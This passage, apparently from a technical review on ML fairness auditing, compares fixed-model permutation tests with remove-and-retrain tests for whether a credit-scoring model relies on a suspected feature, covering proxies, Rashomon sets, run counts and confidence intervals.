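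One remedy, used by Li and Melikechi, is to add a tiny random amount to each categorical value, which gives all columns the same number of cutoffs. In one of their simulations, this raised the probability that a random forest ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one from 0.80 to 0.94. It made little difference to XGBoost's rankings. Another remedy is to raise the minimum size of the final groups. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) shows that this lowers the upper bound on the total importance of noise columns. Switching to SHAP may not be enough, since *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports a similar bias in SHAP scores averaged over a data set.

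A random column normally receives some attribution, so the tester needs to know how much to expect. The usual way to find out is to add noise columns to both models. Hameed and colleagues add four columns of normally distributed numbers and regard any feature that ranks below the best of them as probably unimportant. Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *When Features Beat Noise*, refit the model many times on resampled data and compare each feature with the highest-scoring noise column in each fit. A feature that is as useless as the noise beats the best of k noise columns with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 20 percent for four columns and 5 percent for nineteen. Adding more noise columns therefore reduces false alarms but makes the tester more likely to miss a weak effect.

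The calculation assumes that the feature would behave like the noise columns if it were uninformative. Permuted copies of the feature satisfy this assumption because they have the same values in the same proportions. Normally distributed noise is an unfair benchmark for a two-valued feature in a decision tree.

If the overwriting worked, the suspected feature's attribution should fall to about the level of the permuted copies. If it stays clearly above that level over several runs, the tester should check for a leak or incomplete overwriting before interpreting any other results.

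### Placebo runs and planted features

The simplest placebo run changes only the seed, which shows how much the attributions and group gaps move when the data stay the same. A placebo closer to the real test also overwrites a column. The tester adds a permuted column to the data, trains a model, overwrites that column with a new permutation and trains again. Nothing relevant has changed, so any difference between the two models comes from the procedure.

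A lender may prefer to remove a real feature that everyone believes is irrelevant, such as the last digit of an application number. This checks the actual data preparation, but the feature could be relevant if, for example, application numbers encode a branch or sales channel.

An independent noise column is also an easy case, because suspected features are usually correlated with others. To make a harder one, Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial column to a breast cancer dataset. They computed it from the real features plus noise, so it was correlated with them but gave no additional information about the diagnosis. They then varied how strong the correlation was. A lender could do the same and check whether removing such a column appears to matter.

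Conditional draws can provide this kind of placebo for the suspected feature itself. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo and colleagues) describes the conditional randomization test, in which the tester redraws the feature many times, given the other columns, and calculates the same importance score for the real column and each redrawn one. The original version of the test refits the model for every draw. Each redrawn Z is as strongly connected to P as the real Z, but has no further connection to the outcome. If the same is true of the real Z, its score should look like one of the copies' scores. With 19 copies, the real column would then have the highest score by chance only 1 time in 20. This guarantee depends on knowing how the feature is distributed given the other columns, and refitting a large model this often may take too much compute.

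Placebos measure how often the test finds an effect that doesn't exist, and the tester can plant a feature with a known effect to check whether the test detects real ones. In the loan example, the tester could create a new independent column W with a variance of 1 and add 0.3 × W to every outcome. A model with access to W should learn a coefficient of about 0.3, and removing W should raise the mean squared error by 0.3² = 0.09. If the test misses an effect of that size, its failure to find an effect of Z is little evidence that there is none. The tester can also plant W together with a noisy copy of it to see how the test performs when a proxy is available.

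For real credit data with a yes-or-no outcome, the tester can generate new outcomes from a formula with chosen coefficients. Hameed and colleagues built their synthetic data this way, with 15 numeric features, 5 categorical features and 1,000 cases. The coefficients determined the true order of feature importance.

### How many runs a difference needs

Suppose that a group gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, for the original and the retrained model alike. If the tester trains m models of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two average gaps is

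standard error = 0.02 × √(1/m + 1/m)

With five runs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.013. If the average gap falls by 0.02, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change is about −0.01 to 0.05, so the tester cannot distinguish the fall from chance. With twenty runs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.006 and the interval is about 0.007 to 0.033, so the same fall is fairly convincing.

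With one run of each kind, the gaps would have to differ by about 0.055 before the tester could tell the difference from random variation between runs. The tester needs about 16 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true change of 0.02.

These figures treat the standard deviation as known. If the tester estimates 0.02 from only five runs, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.012 and 0.057. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes the same kind of calculation for a speech recognition model. The authors warn that their estimates, based on six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also found that the required number of runs changed by more than a factor of two when they used more training data. A tester should therefore measure the standard deviation in their own setting.

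Accuracy is a poor guide to this spread. In the same study, six models that differed only in their seed had error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on speech like their training data, but the range was 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. Credit-scoring models are very different from speech models, so the effect may differ in size, but a lender's equally accurate models could still treat groups differently.

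### Seed variation and sampling variation

Repeated seeds measure how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on which applicants happen to be in the data. If the test rows contain 500 people from each of two groups, and about half of each group is approved, the gap in approval rates has a standard error of about 0.03 from sampling alone. Training more models on the same data would not reduce it. Comparing two models on the same applicants helps, because much of this error affects both models equally and cancels.

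More test data do not reduce the variation between seeds. In a study by Ginjala and colleagues, error rates for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rates, spanned 4.68 percentage points across six seeds. The usual confidence interval for a single model, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. When they enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

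Many programs use the same seed for training and for splitting the data, which mixes the variation from the two. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) does this in a check with five seeds and acknowledges that the results reflect both. A shared seed gives a rough idea of the total variation, but a tester needs separate seeds to decide whether to train more models or collect more data. With five splits of the data and five training seeds for each, for example, the tester can compare the variation within each split with the variation between splits.

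Which source matters depends on the question. For the behavior of the training procedure on this lender's existing data, repeated training seeds are enough. To generalize to new applicants, the tester must also vary the data. New splits are a cheap way to do this, but their training sets overlap heavily and the results are not independent. An ordinary t-test would therefore be too confident. Burk and colleagues include a correction in their software that, for J splits, replaces the factor 1/J in the variance of the average with

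1/J + (number of test rows ÷ number of training rows)

With 25 splits that each use 90 percent of the data for training, the factor rises from 0.04 to about 0.15, and the standard error nearly doubles. The second term stays the same however many splits the tester adds, because resplitting the same data adds no new applicants. Burk and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated this correction for permutation importance but not specifically for leave-one-covariate-out.

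### Confidence intervals when the true importance is zero

A feature's leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance is the rise in loss after training without it. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed this measure. A confidence interval for LOCO importance is fairly straightforward to construct when the feature matters, but difficult when training does not need the feature, which is often what the lender hopes to show.

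For example, suppose that a feature in a linear model has a variance of 1, is independent of the other features and has a true coefficient b. Under squared loss, its LOCO importance is b². The tester estimates b with a standard error of 0.01 and squares the result. If b is 0.5, the estimated importance is about 0.25, give or take 0.01, and the errors follow a bell curve. If b is 0, the estimate is the square of a tiny random number. It is never negative, it averages 0.0001, and its distribution is concentrated near zero with a long tail to the right. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes a bell curve, so the interval does not have its stated coverage when b is 0.

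The same happens with more complex models. When the removed feature isn't useful, the full and reduced models make nearly the same predictions, and the variation in the difference between their losses shrinks toward zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman explain that the error of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/√n when the importance is positive, 1/n when it is zero, and at a rate between the two for features that barely matter. They knew of no confidence interval that has the right coverage in all these cases and is also as narrow as each case allows.

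*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) proposes a workaround, which is to measure the two losses on separate parts of the data. Each loss then has its own sampling error, which does not vanish when the models agree. But this makes the test much weaker. In simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, it had little power to detect features that mattered and needed a large sample to control false alarms.

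Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to widen the interval on each side by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome. If the noise in the loan example's outcome has a variance of 1, the outcome has a variance of 3 and s is about 1.73. With 10,000 cases, the interval grows by about 0.017 on each side, which is enough to hide an independent feature with a coefficient of up to about 0.13. Another proposal is to add random noise to the estimate itself, but they consider this unnecessary. They describe all three methods as ad hoc.

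More recently, *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) builds an ordinary interval for positive values and adds zero unless a separate test rules it out. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid relying on a bell curve by comparing losses case by case with a rank-based test. On the breast cancer data, their test found important features and controlled false alarms, while methods that relied on wider intervals found no important features. However, the test replaces the feature with conditional draws and queries one fixed model, so it does not measure what happens after retraining.

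A lender whose retrained models are about as accurate as the originals should therefore report an upper limit on the increase in error, for example that removing the feature raises the squared error by no more than 0.02. Whether that increase is small enough to ignore depends on how it would affect the lender and its applicants.

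## What retraining can show about the original model

A fixed-model test takes less compute than a retraining test and examines the lender's actual model. The main reason to retrain is that fixed-model tests often use cases that could not exist, and the model's predictions for those cases may be meaningless.

### Impossible cases

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy status. Once a tester permutes pregnancy status, the model has to score pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions permuted records of retired children and of people who finished high school before they were born. To score such records, the model must extrapolate beyond the range of its training data, where its predictions depend heavily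 on what type of model it is.

Hooker and Mentch show how permuting a feature can make it appear to matter when it has no effect. They use two features, A and B, which range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The outcome equals A plus a little noise, and B has no effect. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 cases. Because A and B rise together, almost no case combines a high value of one with a low value of the other. A tree divides the data into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. A box that covers one of these empty corners must also include some training cases, which come from the high end of the data in some trees and from the low end in others. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore change with B. Permuting B moves many cases into the corners, so their predictions change and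 B appears to matter.

Their main simulation has ten features and this outcome:

Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version all the features are independent. In the other, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 cases at a time, and scored each feature by its permute-and-predict importance:

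importance of feature j = loss of the trained model with column j permuted − its loss on the intact data

All three kinds of model ranked the features correctly when the features were independent, but only the linear models did with the correlation. The forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

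When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation, only the random forests exaggerated the importance of x₁ and x₂ in this way. Their neural networks fitted the data about as well as the linear models and gave x₁ and x₂ roughly the importance they would have if the features were independent. The size of the exaggeration probably depends on how well a flexible model has learned the real relationship.

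SHAP values can have the same problem, because the marginal version also runs the model on mixed records. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with interaction terms to predict Boston house prices in thousands of dollars. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0, the attribution for the tax rate was 448. One of the altered records used to compute that attribution had a predicted price of about −1,000.

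Extrapolation is less of a problem for a lender examining one particular model than these examples suggest. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of the same paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) explain that they want to estimate something about the underlying relationship rather than conduct a "model audit" of a fixed model. If a forest's score changes when B changes, the forest relies on B, and permutation detects this correctly. But that reliance may never affect a real applicant. A tester can check whether it does by trying only plausible values, for example with the conditional draws described in the previous section. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation scores unreliable.

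### Measures that train a new model

Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that avoid impossible cases, including two that correspond to retraining tests:

- **Drop-and-relearn:** delete column j, train a new model and record the rise in loss. This is the leave-one-covariate-out measure.
- **Permute-and-relearn:** permute column j, train a new model on the altered data and record the rise in loss.

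In the simulation, these measures ranked the features in the same order for all three kinds of model. They also ranked x₁ and x₂ lower when the two were correlated, because each can partly replace the other.

For linear models fitted by least squares, a theorem explains the agreement. It assumes that the average value of feature j, given the other features, is a linear function of them. The relearning measures then all depend on the same quantity, up to a factor of two and a small error:

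βⱼ² × Σ δᵢⱼ²

Here βⱼ is the feature's coefficient, and δᵢⱼ is the part of its value for case i that a linear regression on the other features cannot predict. Permute-and-predict importance has the same form, but with the feature's whole deviation from its mean, xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ, in place of δᵢⱼ. In a linear model, then, the main difference between the two tests is that a fixed-model test counts all of the feature's variation, while a retraining test counts only the part that the other features cannot reproduce.

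Permute-and-relearn importance and drop-and-relearn importance should be equal in large samples, although Hooker and Mentch's theorem states that the first is twice the second. Their proof relies on a permuted column getting a coefficient near zero, so the new model's predictions approach those of a model trained without the column. The factor of two applies to tests that feed random replacement values into a fixed model, because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives the same factor for permuting a variable in a fixed linear model instead of dropping it.

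Removing and permuting also give different results when a tester does either to several features at once. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) reports that, on several public data sets, accuracy was almost the same whether a single variable was removed or permuted, but permuting several variables reduced accuracy more than removing them. A forest rarely splits on the one useless column that permuting leaves in the data, but it is bound to split on such columns more often when there are many.

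Hooker and Mentch also compared the two approaches on real data, using random forests to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature appeared important under permute-and-predict but quite unimportant under permute-and-relearn. The other features, which include the season and how warm it feels, can probably supply most of the information that temperature adds. The retraining result is useful for choosing which measurements to collect, but it does not show that the original forest ignores temperature.

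### Remove and retrain

The best-known demonstration of how much retraining matters comes from image recognition. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to compare attribution methods, which rank the pixels in each image by importance. The tester replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average color in both the training and test images, then trains new networks from scratch. If the method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

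As a baseline, they replaced 90 percent of the pixels at random in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The results were:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on clean images | 76.68% |
| Trained on clean images, tested on altered ones | 0.5% |
| Trained and tested on altered images | 63.53% |

The altered images evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them. The original network failed on them largely because they looked nothing like its training images, so its failure is poor evidence of which pixels it had relied on. The retrained networks' success isn't evidence of that either, because they may have learned to use whatever pixels were left.

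Hooker, Erhan and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't fall, either the original model did not use those inputs or other inputs duplicate them.

An example from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues shows how a retraining test can miss a model's reliance on a feature. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained a signal about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A fixed linear model lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until the removals reached the informative features. Hooker and colleagues count this in favor of retraining, since the 12 features contain no information about the label.

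However, the original model did rely on the 12 signal-free features, as the fixed-model test indicated. All 16 features contain a shared disturbance about ten times as large as the signal. By giving weight to the 12, a linear model can estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The retrained models could work without the 12 because the four informative features are enough to cancel most of the disturbance. Retraining was therefore better than the fixed-model test for finding which features contain the signal, but worse for finding which features the original model used.

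### Why only a loss of accuracy is evidence

If the original model ignores the suspected feature, a learner without access to that feature could produce the same model. The best model that learner could produce is therefore at least as accurate as the original. So if the best possible retrained model is less accurate than the original, the original must have relied on the feature.

To put the same argument in symbols, let L(f) be the expected loss of the original model f, and let L₋ⱼ be the lowest expected loss of any model of the same kind that ignores feature j. If f ignores j, then f is one of those models, so L₋ⱼ ≤ L(f). Therefore, if L₋ⱼ > L(f), f does not ignore j.

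If L₋ⱼ is no higher than L(f), the original model may still rely on the feature, as in the earlier case of two nearly identical columns. The result shows only that some model without the feature predicts as well as the original. A lender that finds no loss of accuracy therefore still does not know whether its current model uses the feature.

A fall in accuracy is good evidence that the original model relied on the removed feature only if the retrained model comes from the same class, meaning the same set of possible models. If the original is a neural network and the retrained model is a linear regression, the regression may do worse because it cannot represent what the network computed.

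The two models must also be equally well trained. The argument concerns the best possible model without the feature, but a tester sees only the models that training produced. If training typically falls short of the best model by 0.02, a rise in loss of 0.02 does not prove that the original model relied on the feature. Placebo runs help estimate this shortfall. Selection can create a similar problem. If a lender kept the best of 50 candidate models, it should not compare that model with a single retrained one, because picking the best of 50 gives the original an advantage unrelated to the feature. The lender could instead train 50 candidates without the feature, choose the best in the same way, and compare the two chosen models on cases not used to make either choice.

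Hooker, Mentch and Zhou give an example in which ordinary training leads a retraining test to produce too many false positives. They added noise columns to a version of their ten-feature data, each with a correlation of 0.7 with one of the real features. Given the real features, these columns add no information about the outcome. They then permuted the noise columns, retrained the forests and tested whether accuracy fell significantly. The false positive rate should have been about 5 percent, but in many settings it was far higher, especially with many noise columns. When they instead replaced the columns with conditional draws, which preserve the correlations, the rate returned to about 5 percent.

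These false alarms are about the information in the data. The original forests may well have used the correlated columns as rough substitutes for the real features. If so, the fall in accuracy would correctly indicate that the forests relied on those columns, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the columns contain information the real features lack.

The tester must also compare the retrained models with the original model, not just with new models trained on the unaltered data. Suppose the lender's existing model in the loan example is 0.9P + L, which ignores Z, perhaps because an earlier team never had that column. New models trained with Z have a loss 0.19 lower than new models trained without it, which shows that Z is useful to the training procedure. But the existing model has the same loss as the models trained without Z, so there is no evidence that the existing model relies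 on Z.

### The two tests on the loan example

The original model in the loan example is Z + L. When a tester permutes Z, about half of the applicants keep their value and the other half get the opposite one. For an applicant whose value flips between +1 and −1, the score changes by 2, which adds 4 to the expected squared error. The average increase is therefore

½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2

When the tester retrains a linear model without Z, the best available model is 0.9P + L, because P takes over much of the work that Z did. Its predictions differ from the original's by Z − 0.9P. Since Z and P each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the increase in squared error is

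variance of (Z − 0.9P) = 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² = 0.19

If the noise in the outcome has a variance of 1, the loss rises from 1 to 3 in the fixed-model test and from 1 to 1.19 after retraining. Both numbers are correct. The original model relies heavily on Z, but a new model can recover most of the lost accuracy from P.

The gap between the tests depends on the strength of the proxy. If the correlation between Z and P is r, retraining without Z raises the loss by 1 − r², while permuting Z in the original always raises it by 2:

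| Correlation between Z and P | Permuting Z in the original model | Retraining without Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

At a correlation of 1, the columns are copies, so Z + L is one of many linear models that predict equally well. The retraining test then cannot detect the original model's reliance on Z. The test is weakest when a strong proxy exists, which is also when lenders worry most about discrimination.

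The result also depends on the learner. If the noise in P is normally distributed, a flexible learner can use the fact that Z takes only two values, so its loss without Z is only about 0.06 higher than the original model's.

If a tester knows which features the original model ignores, removing them before retraining can make the result more informative. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues recommend this when the learning algorithm explicitly selects its inputs, so that the new model can't start using those features. In the loan example, the original model ignores P. Removing P along with Z leaves only L, and the loss rises by 1 instead of 0.19. The larger figure is closer to what the lender wants to know, because it measures how much the original model gained from Z given the other features it used.

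### Reading the two results together

The fixed-model test in this table checks whether individual outputs change, not just whether the average loss changes. The retraining test compares the original model's loss with that of well-trained models from the same class.

| | Retrained models have a higher loss than the original | Retrained models do about as well as the original |
|---|---|---|
| **The original's outputs change with the feature** | The original relies on the feature, and the other features cannot fully replace it. | The original relies on the feature, but a new model can do without it. |
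| **The original's outputs do not change with the feature** | The results conflict, so one of the tests has probably gone wrong. | The original ignores the feature, and a new model can do without it. |

In the loan example, Z belongs in the upper left cell. If P were a nearly perfect copy of Z, the rise in loss after retraining would be too small to detect, and Z would belong in the upper right cell instead. The lender could then remove Z with little loss of accuracy, but this might not change how the lender treats applicants, because the new model could use P in the same way.

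P belongs in the lower right cell because the original model gives it no weight and retraining without it changes nothing. This result shows that the original doesn't rely on P itself, but a suspected feature in this cell could still have proxies that influence the model. A lender that tests sex and finds no effect would also have to test likely proxies, such as occupation.

Results in the lower left cell contradict the argument about the best retrained model, so they need to be investigated. The retrained models may be poorly trained, or the tester may have compared them with new models instead of the original. The fixed-model test could also be wrong if the tester left a derived column unchanged or tried too narrow a range of values to cross a threshold.

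If both the fixed-model test and retraining indicate that the original model relies on the feature, retraining also gives an estimate of how much performance the model would lose without it. The fixed-model test is usually a more direct way to check for reliance alone, and it takes less work. Retraining is more useful for this check when the tester cannot query the original on altered records, for example because a vendor has released only the model's past predictions and their accuracy.

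### Why a larger fall in accuracy need not mean greater reliance

Ranking features by how much accuracy falls when each one is removed and the model is retrained can misrepresent how much the original model relies on them. In the loan example, the original gives Z and L the same coefficient, both have a variance of 1, and permuting either one raises the loss by 2. Retraining without L raises the loss by 1, because nothing in the data can replace L, while retraining without Z raises it by 0.19. A ranking by retraining would make L look more than five times as important as Z, although the original relies on them equally.

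Critics of ROAR have found the same weakness in image data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) proves that an attribution can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. In its counterexample, the data have two features, each set by a fair coin toss, and the label is a copy of feature 1. The model is equally likely to treat either feature as important, and one attribution marks whichever feature that is. When it marks feature 2, removing that feature leaves the label fully predictable. A second attribution always marks feature 1, so it contains no information about the model. It still gets the better ROAR score, because removing feature 1 always removes all the information the data contain about the label.

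A further test used real images from three data sets and nine kinds of attribution or baseline map. The maps were blurred before being used to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring uses only what is already in the map, so it cannot make the map more informative about the model. Even so, one form of blurring lowered the retrained networks' accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74.

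The shape of the removed area appears to explain this. On a data set of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image without using a model to choose the pixels. The retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28 percent when they formed a single rectangle. Neighboring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps much more easily than a large hole. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the attribution maps are alongside the ROAR scores, but they do not reject the method.

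Removing a block of related columns from a credit data set is much like cutting a rectangle out of an image, because both remove features that could have replaced one another. Suppose a tester compares removing all the delinquency columns with removing the same number of randomly chosen columns. Performance may fall more in the first case simply because no delinquency columns remain to replace the ones removed. The comparison would therefore show little about which columns the original model used.

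Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, point out that a single intact column can keep accuracy from falling at all, and show that the result also depends on how the data are coded. Two classes might differ a little in many columns, so that a tester must remove all of them before accuracy falls. After a change of coordinates, the whole difference might lie in one column, and removing it would lower accuracy. A lender's test results could change in a similar way after it replaced its income and debt columns with their ratio, even if its models' predictions stayed the same.

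Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute the problem to the difference between the features a model uses and those available in the data. They propose keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer. Because the earlier layers do not change, the retrained network stays closer to the original and is less able to use features that the original ignored. The method is also about 100 times as fast as full retraining in their setup.

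This is a sensible compromise for neural networks, although the evidence for it is partly circular. Cai and colleagues favor their procedure because it ranks attribution methods in the order they expected from theory. When the method they had expected to do well performed about as badly as random choice on one large network, they looked for the fault in that method rather than in their procedure.

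### Many models, equally accurate

Even a careful retraining test reports on only some of the models that would predict well. The earlier definition of model reliance, the loss after scrambling a feature divided by the loss before, applies to one model at a time. Fisher and colleagues extend it to a whole class of models. They choose a reference model and a tolerance ε, and consider every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. They call this collection the Rashomon set. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance within the set:

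[lowest reliance in the set, highest reliance in the set]

In the loan example, we can use the original model as the reference and compare all linear models with it. Shifting weight from Z to P makes predictions slightly worse. If a model gives Z a coefficient of 1 − d and makes the best possible use of P to compensate, its loss is 0.19d² above the original's. With a tolerance of 0.05, d can range from about −0.51 to 0.51, since √(0.05 ÷ 0.19) ≈ 0.51, so the coefficient on Z can be anywhere between about 0.49 and 1.51.

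If the noise in the outcome has a variance of 1, the original's reliance on Z is 3 and the model class reliance is about 1.5 to 5.1. Every linear model within this tolerance relies on Z, but some rely on it far less than others. A lender that wants to reduce its model's use of Z could choose one of those, which would raise the squared error by at most 0.05.

Retraining without Z produces the model 0.9P + L. When the tolerance reaches 0.19, the Rashomon set includes this model, and the lower end of the range falls to 1 or below. Retraining therefore shows how much accuracy loss the lender must tolerate for the set to include a model without Z. It does not show the upper end of the range or where the original model lies within it.

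Training many models with different seeds is a poor substitute for calculating the range. Each run is optimized to minimize the loss, so the resulting models may cluster around one solution and miss others that are almost as accurate. Fisher and colleagues instead search the class for the models with the lowest and highest reliance. They provide methods for linear models and for kernel regression, which is more flexible. They describe the calculation as an open problem for neural networks and other models that are hard to train to a guaranteed optimum.

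The range is most useful when the original model is secret. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They could not query COMPAS on altered records, but a public data set from Broward County, Florida, included its scores. They used kernel models to predict these scores from the other variables in the data set and calculated how much a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting the scores well.

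"All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" concluded that race, sex and possible proxies missing from its data were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in the class the paper studied relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS, which outsiders cannot check directly. Race, sex and their proxies may still have a smaller influence, which could matter to a defendant near a cutoff.

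A lender with access to its own model can directly measure how much that model relies on a feature. It may still want to know the range of reliance across accurate models of the same class. A narrow range suggests that any such model would rely on the feature to a similar degree, while a wide one means that the lender can choose among accurate models that rely on it to different degrees.

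## How correlated features take the removed feature's place

In the loan example, the original model Z + L scores the two groups 2 points apart on average. When a tester overwrites Z and retrains, a linear learner gives weight to P, which the original model ignored. Most of the gap between the groups then returns.

### The substitution in the loan example

Without Z, the learner has only P and L to predict the outcome Y = Z + L + noise. P and L are independent, so it can set their coefficients separately. The coefficient for L stays at 1. For P, least squares divides the covariance with the outcome by the variance:

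Cov(P, Y) ÷ Var(P) = Cov(P, Z) ÷ 1 = 0.9

P has no effect of its own on the outcome. It gets this weight because it is the best remaining clue to Z.

P averages 0.9 in one group and −0.9 in the other. The retrained model, 0.9P + L, therefore gives the groups average scores of 0.81 and −0.81. Removing the group marker has narrowed the gap between the groups by only 19 percent, to 1.62.

For any correlation r between Z and P, the remaining gap is 2r², while the squared error rises by 1 − r², as the previous section showed. A retrained model that recovers more accuracy therefore keeps more of the gap. If removing the group marker barely reduces the accuracy of a lender's model, almost all of the gap is probably still there. The relationship is exact here because P is useful only as a clue to Z. It would be looser if P also had predictive value of its own.

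The flexible learner from the previous section keeps even more of the gap. When the noise in P is normally distributed, the learner's best prediction of Z is the S-shaped curve tanh(4.74P). At P = 0.5, this curve gives 0.98, while the linear model predicts 0.45.

| Columns available | Rise in squared error | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Z, P and L | 0 | 2 |
| P and L, linear learner | 0.19 | 1.62 |
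| P and L, flexible learner | 0.06 | 1.88 |
| L only | 1 | 0 |

Only removing P as well closes the gap.

A general formula links gaps like these to correlations. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, prove that the gap between two groups' average scores is

|r| × σ ÷ √(p(1 − p))

where r is the correlation between the score and group membership, σ is the standard deviation of the score and p is one group's share of the population. For 0.9P + L, r is about 0.60, σ is about 1.35 and p is 0.5, which again gives 1.62. The formula also shows why a weak correlation can matter for a small group. A correlation of 0.2 means a gap of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, but 0.92 if one group makes up 5 percent of the population.

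### When many features share the work

Several columns can together take the removed feature's place. Suppose that, instead of P, the data contain ten columns that each have a correlation of 0.5 with Z and their own independent noise. One such column alone would preserve a gap of 0.50. All ten together preserve a gap of 1.54, but the linear learner gives each a coefficient of only 0.15, so a tester looking for a single replacement for Z would not find one.

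Bladen, Cutler and Wisler study this kind of sharing in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*. In their setup, each of p features is the sum of its own independent component and Δ times every other feature's component. The features are independent when Δ is 0 and become identical as Δ approaches 1. With three features, a Δ of 0.5 produces pairwise correlations of 0.83, so Δ is not itself a correlation.

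They measure importance as the square root of the rise in squared error. For a feature with coefficient β in a linear regression, the results are:

- permute-and-predict importance = β × √(2 × variance of the feature)
- leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance = β × (1 − Δ) × √(1 + c), or roughly β × (1 − Δ)

Only LOCO importance shrinks toward zero as the features become more alike. With three features, a Δ of 0.5 and a coefficient of 1, LOCO importance is 0.60 and permute-and-predict importance is 1.73.

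Bladen and colleagues call the c in the LOCO formula the coefficient of absorption. When a tester scrambles one feature and retrains, the coefficient of every other feature changes by c × β. They assume that the others absorb equal amounts, which is reasonable because the features in the setup are interchangeable. As Δ approaches 1, c approaches 1/(p − 1), so with twelve features none absorbs more than about 9 percent of the lost coefficient.

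Their exact formula for c is a conjecture. They assumed that LOCO importance is proportional to the feature's t-statistic (the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error) and worked backward to the value of c that would make this true. Simulated values then matched the formula with no visible bias. The LOCO result, unlike the permute-and-predict result, depends on this conjecture.

The conjecture in fact follows from standard regression theory, at least in large samples. When a regression loses a feature, each remaining coefficient changes by β times the coefficient that the remaining feature would get in a regression predicting the lost one. If all features have the same variance and the same covariance with one another, those coefficients all equal

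c = covariance ÷ (variance + (p − 2) × covariance)

In the setup, the variance is 1 + (p − 1)Δ² and the covariance is 2Δ + (p − 2)Δ². Substituting these gives the conjectured formula. The same rule explains the loan example, where regressing Z on P gives a coefficient of 0.9 and the coefficient of P changes from 0 to 0.9. A tester with a linear model can therefore predict the substitution without retraining by regressing the suspected feature on the others.

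Bladen and colleagues checked the formulas on simulated data with 3 to 12 features and 20 to 2,000 cases, generating 100 data sets for each combination of settings. Linear regressions matched the formulas closely, except that LOCO importance was too high when there were few cases and many features. Random forests followed the same broad trends less closely. Both measures were well below the formulas' values when the features were independent, and LOCO importance was too low at low collinearity and too high at high collinearity. The paper's conclusion that the framework generalizes "very well" to forests is generous. The forests were also trained on data with a linear outcome and the same pattern of collinearity, so the simulations don't show how forests behave on more complicated data.

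### Finding the substitutes

A reconstruction test, which predicts the removed feature from the remaining columns, shows whether substitution is possible. Ceccon and colleagues obtained these AUCs on public data sets, where 0.5 is chance:

| Data set | Attribute predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Marital status | 0.99 |
| Adult (income) | Gender | 0.93 |
| German (credit) | Age, 25 or under | 0.79 |
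| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 0.69 |
| Folktables (employment) | Race | 0.68 |

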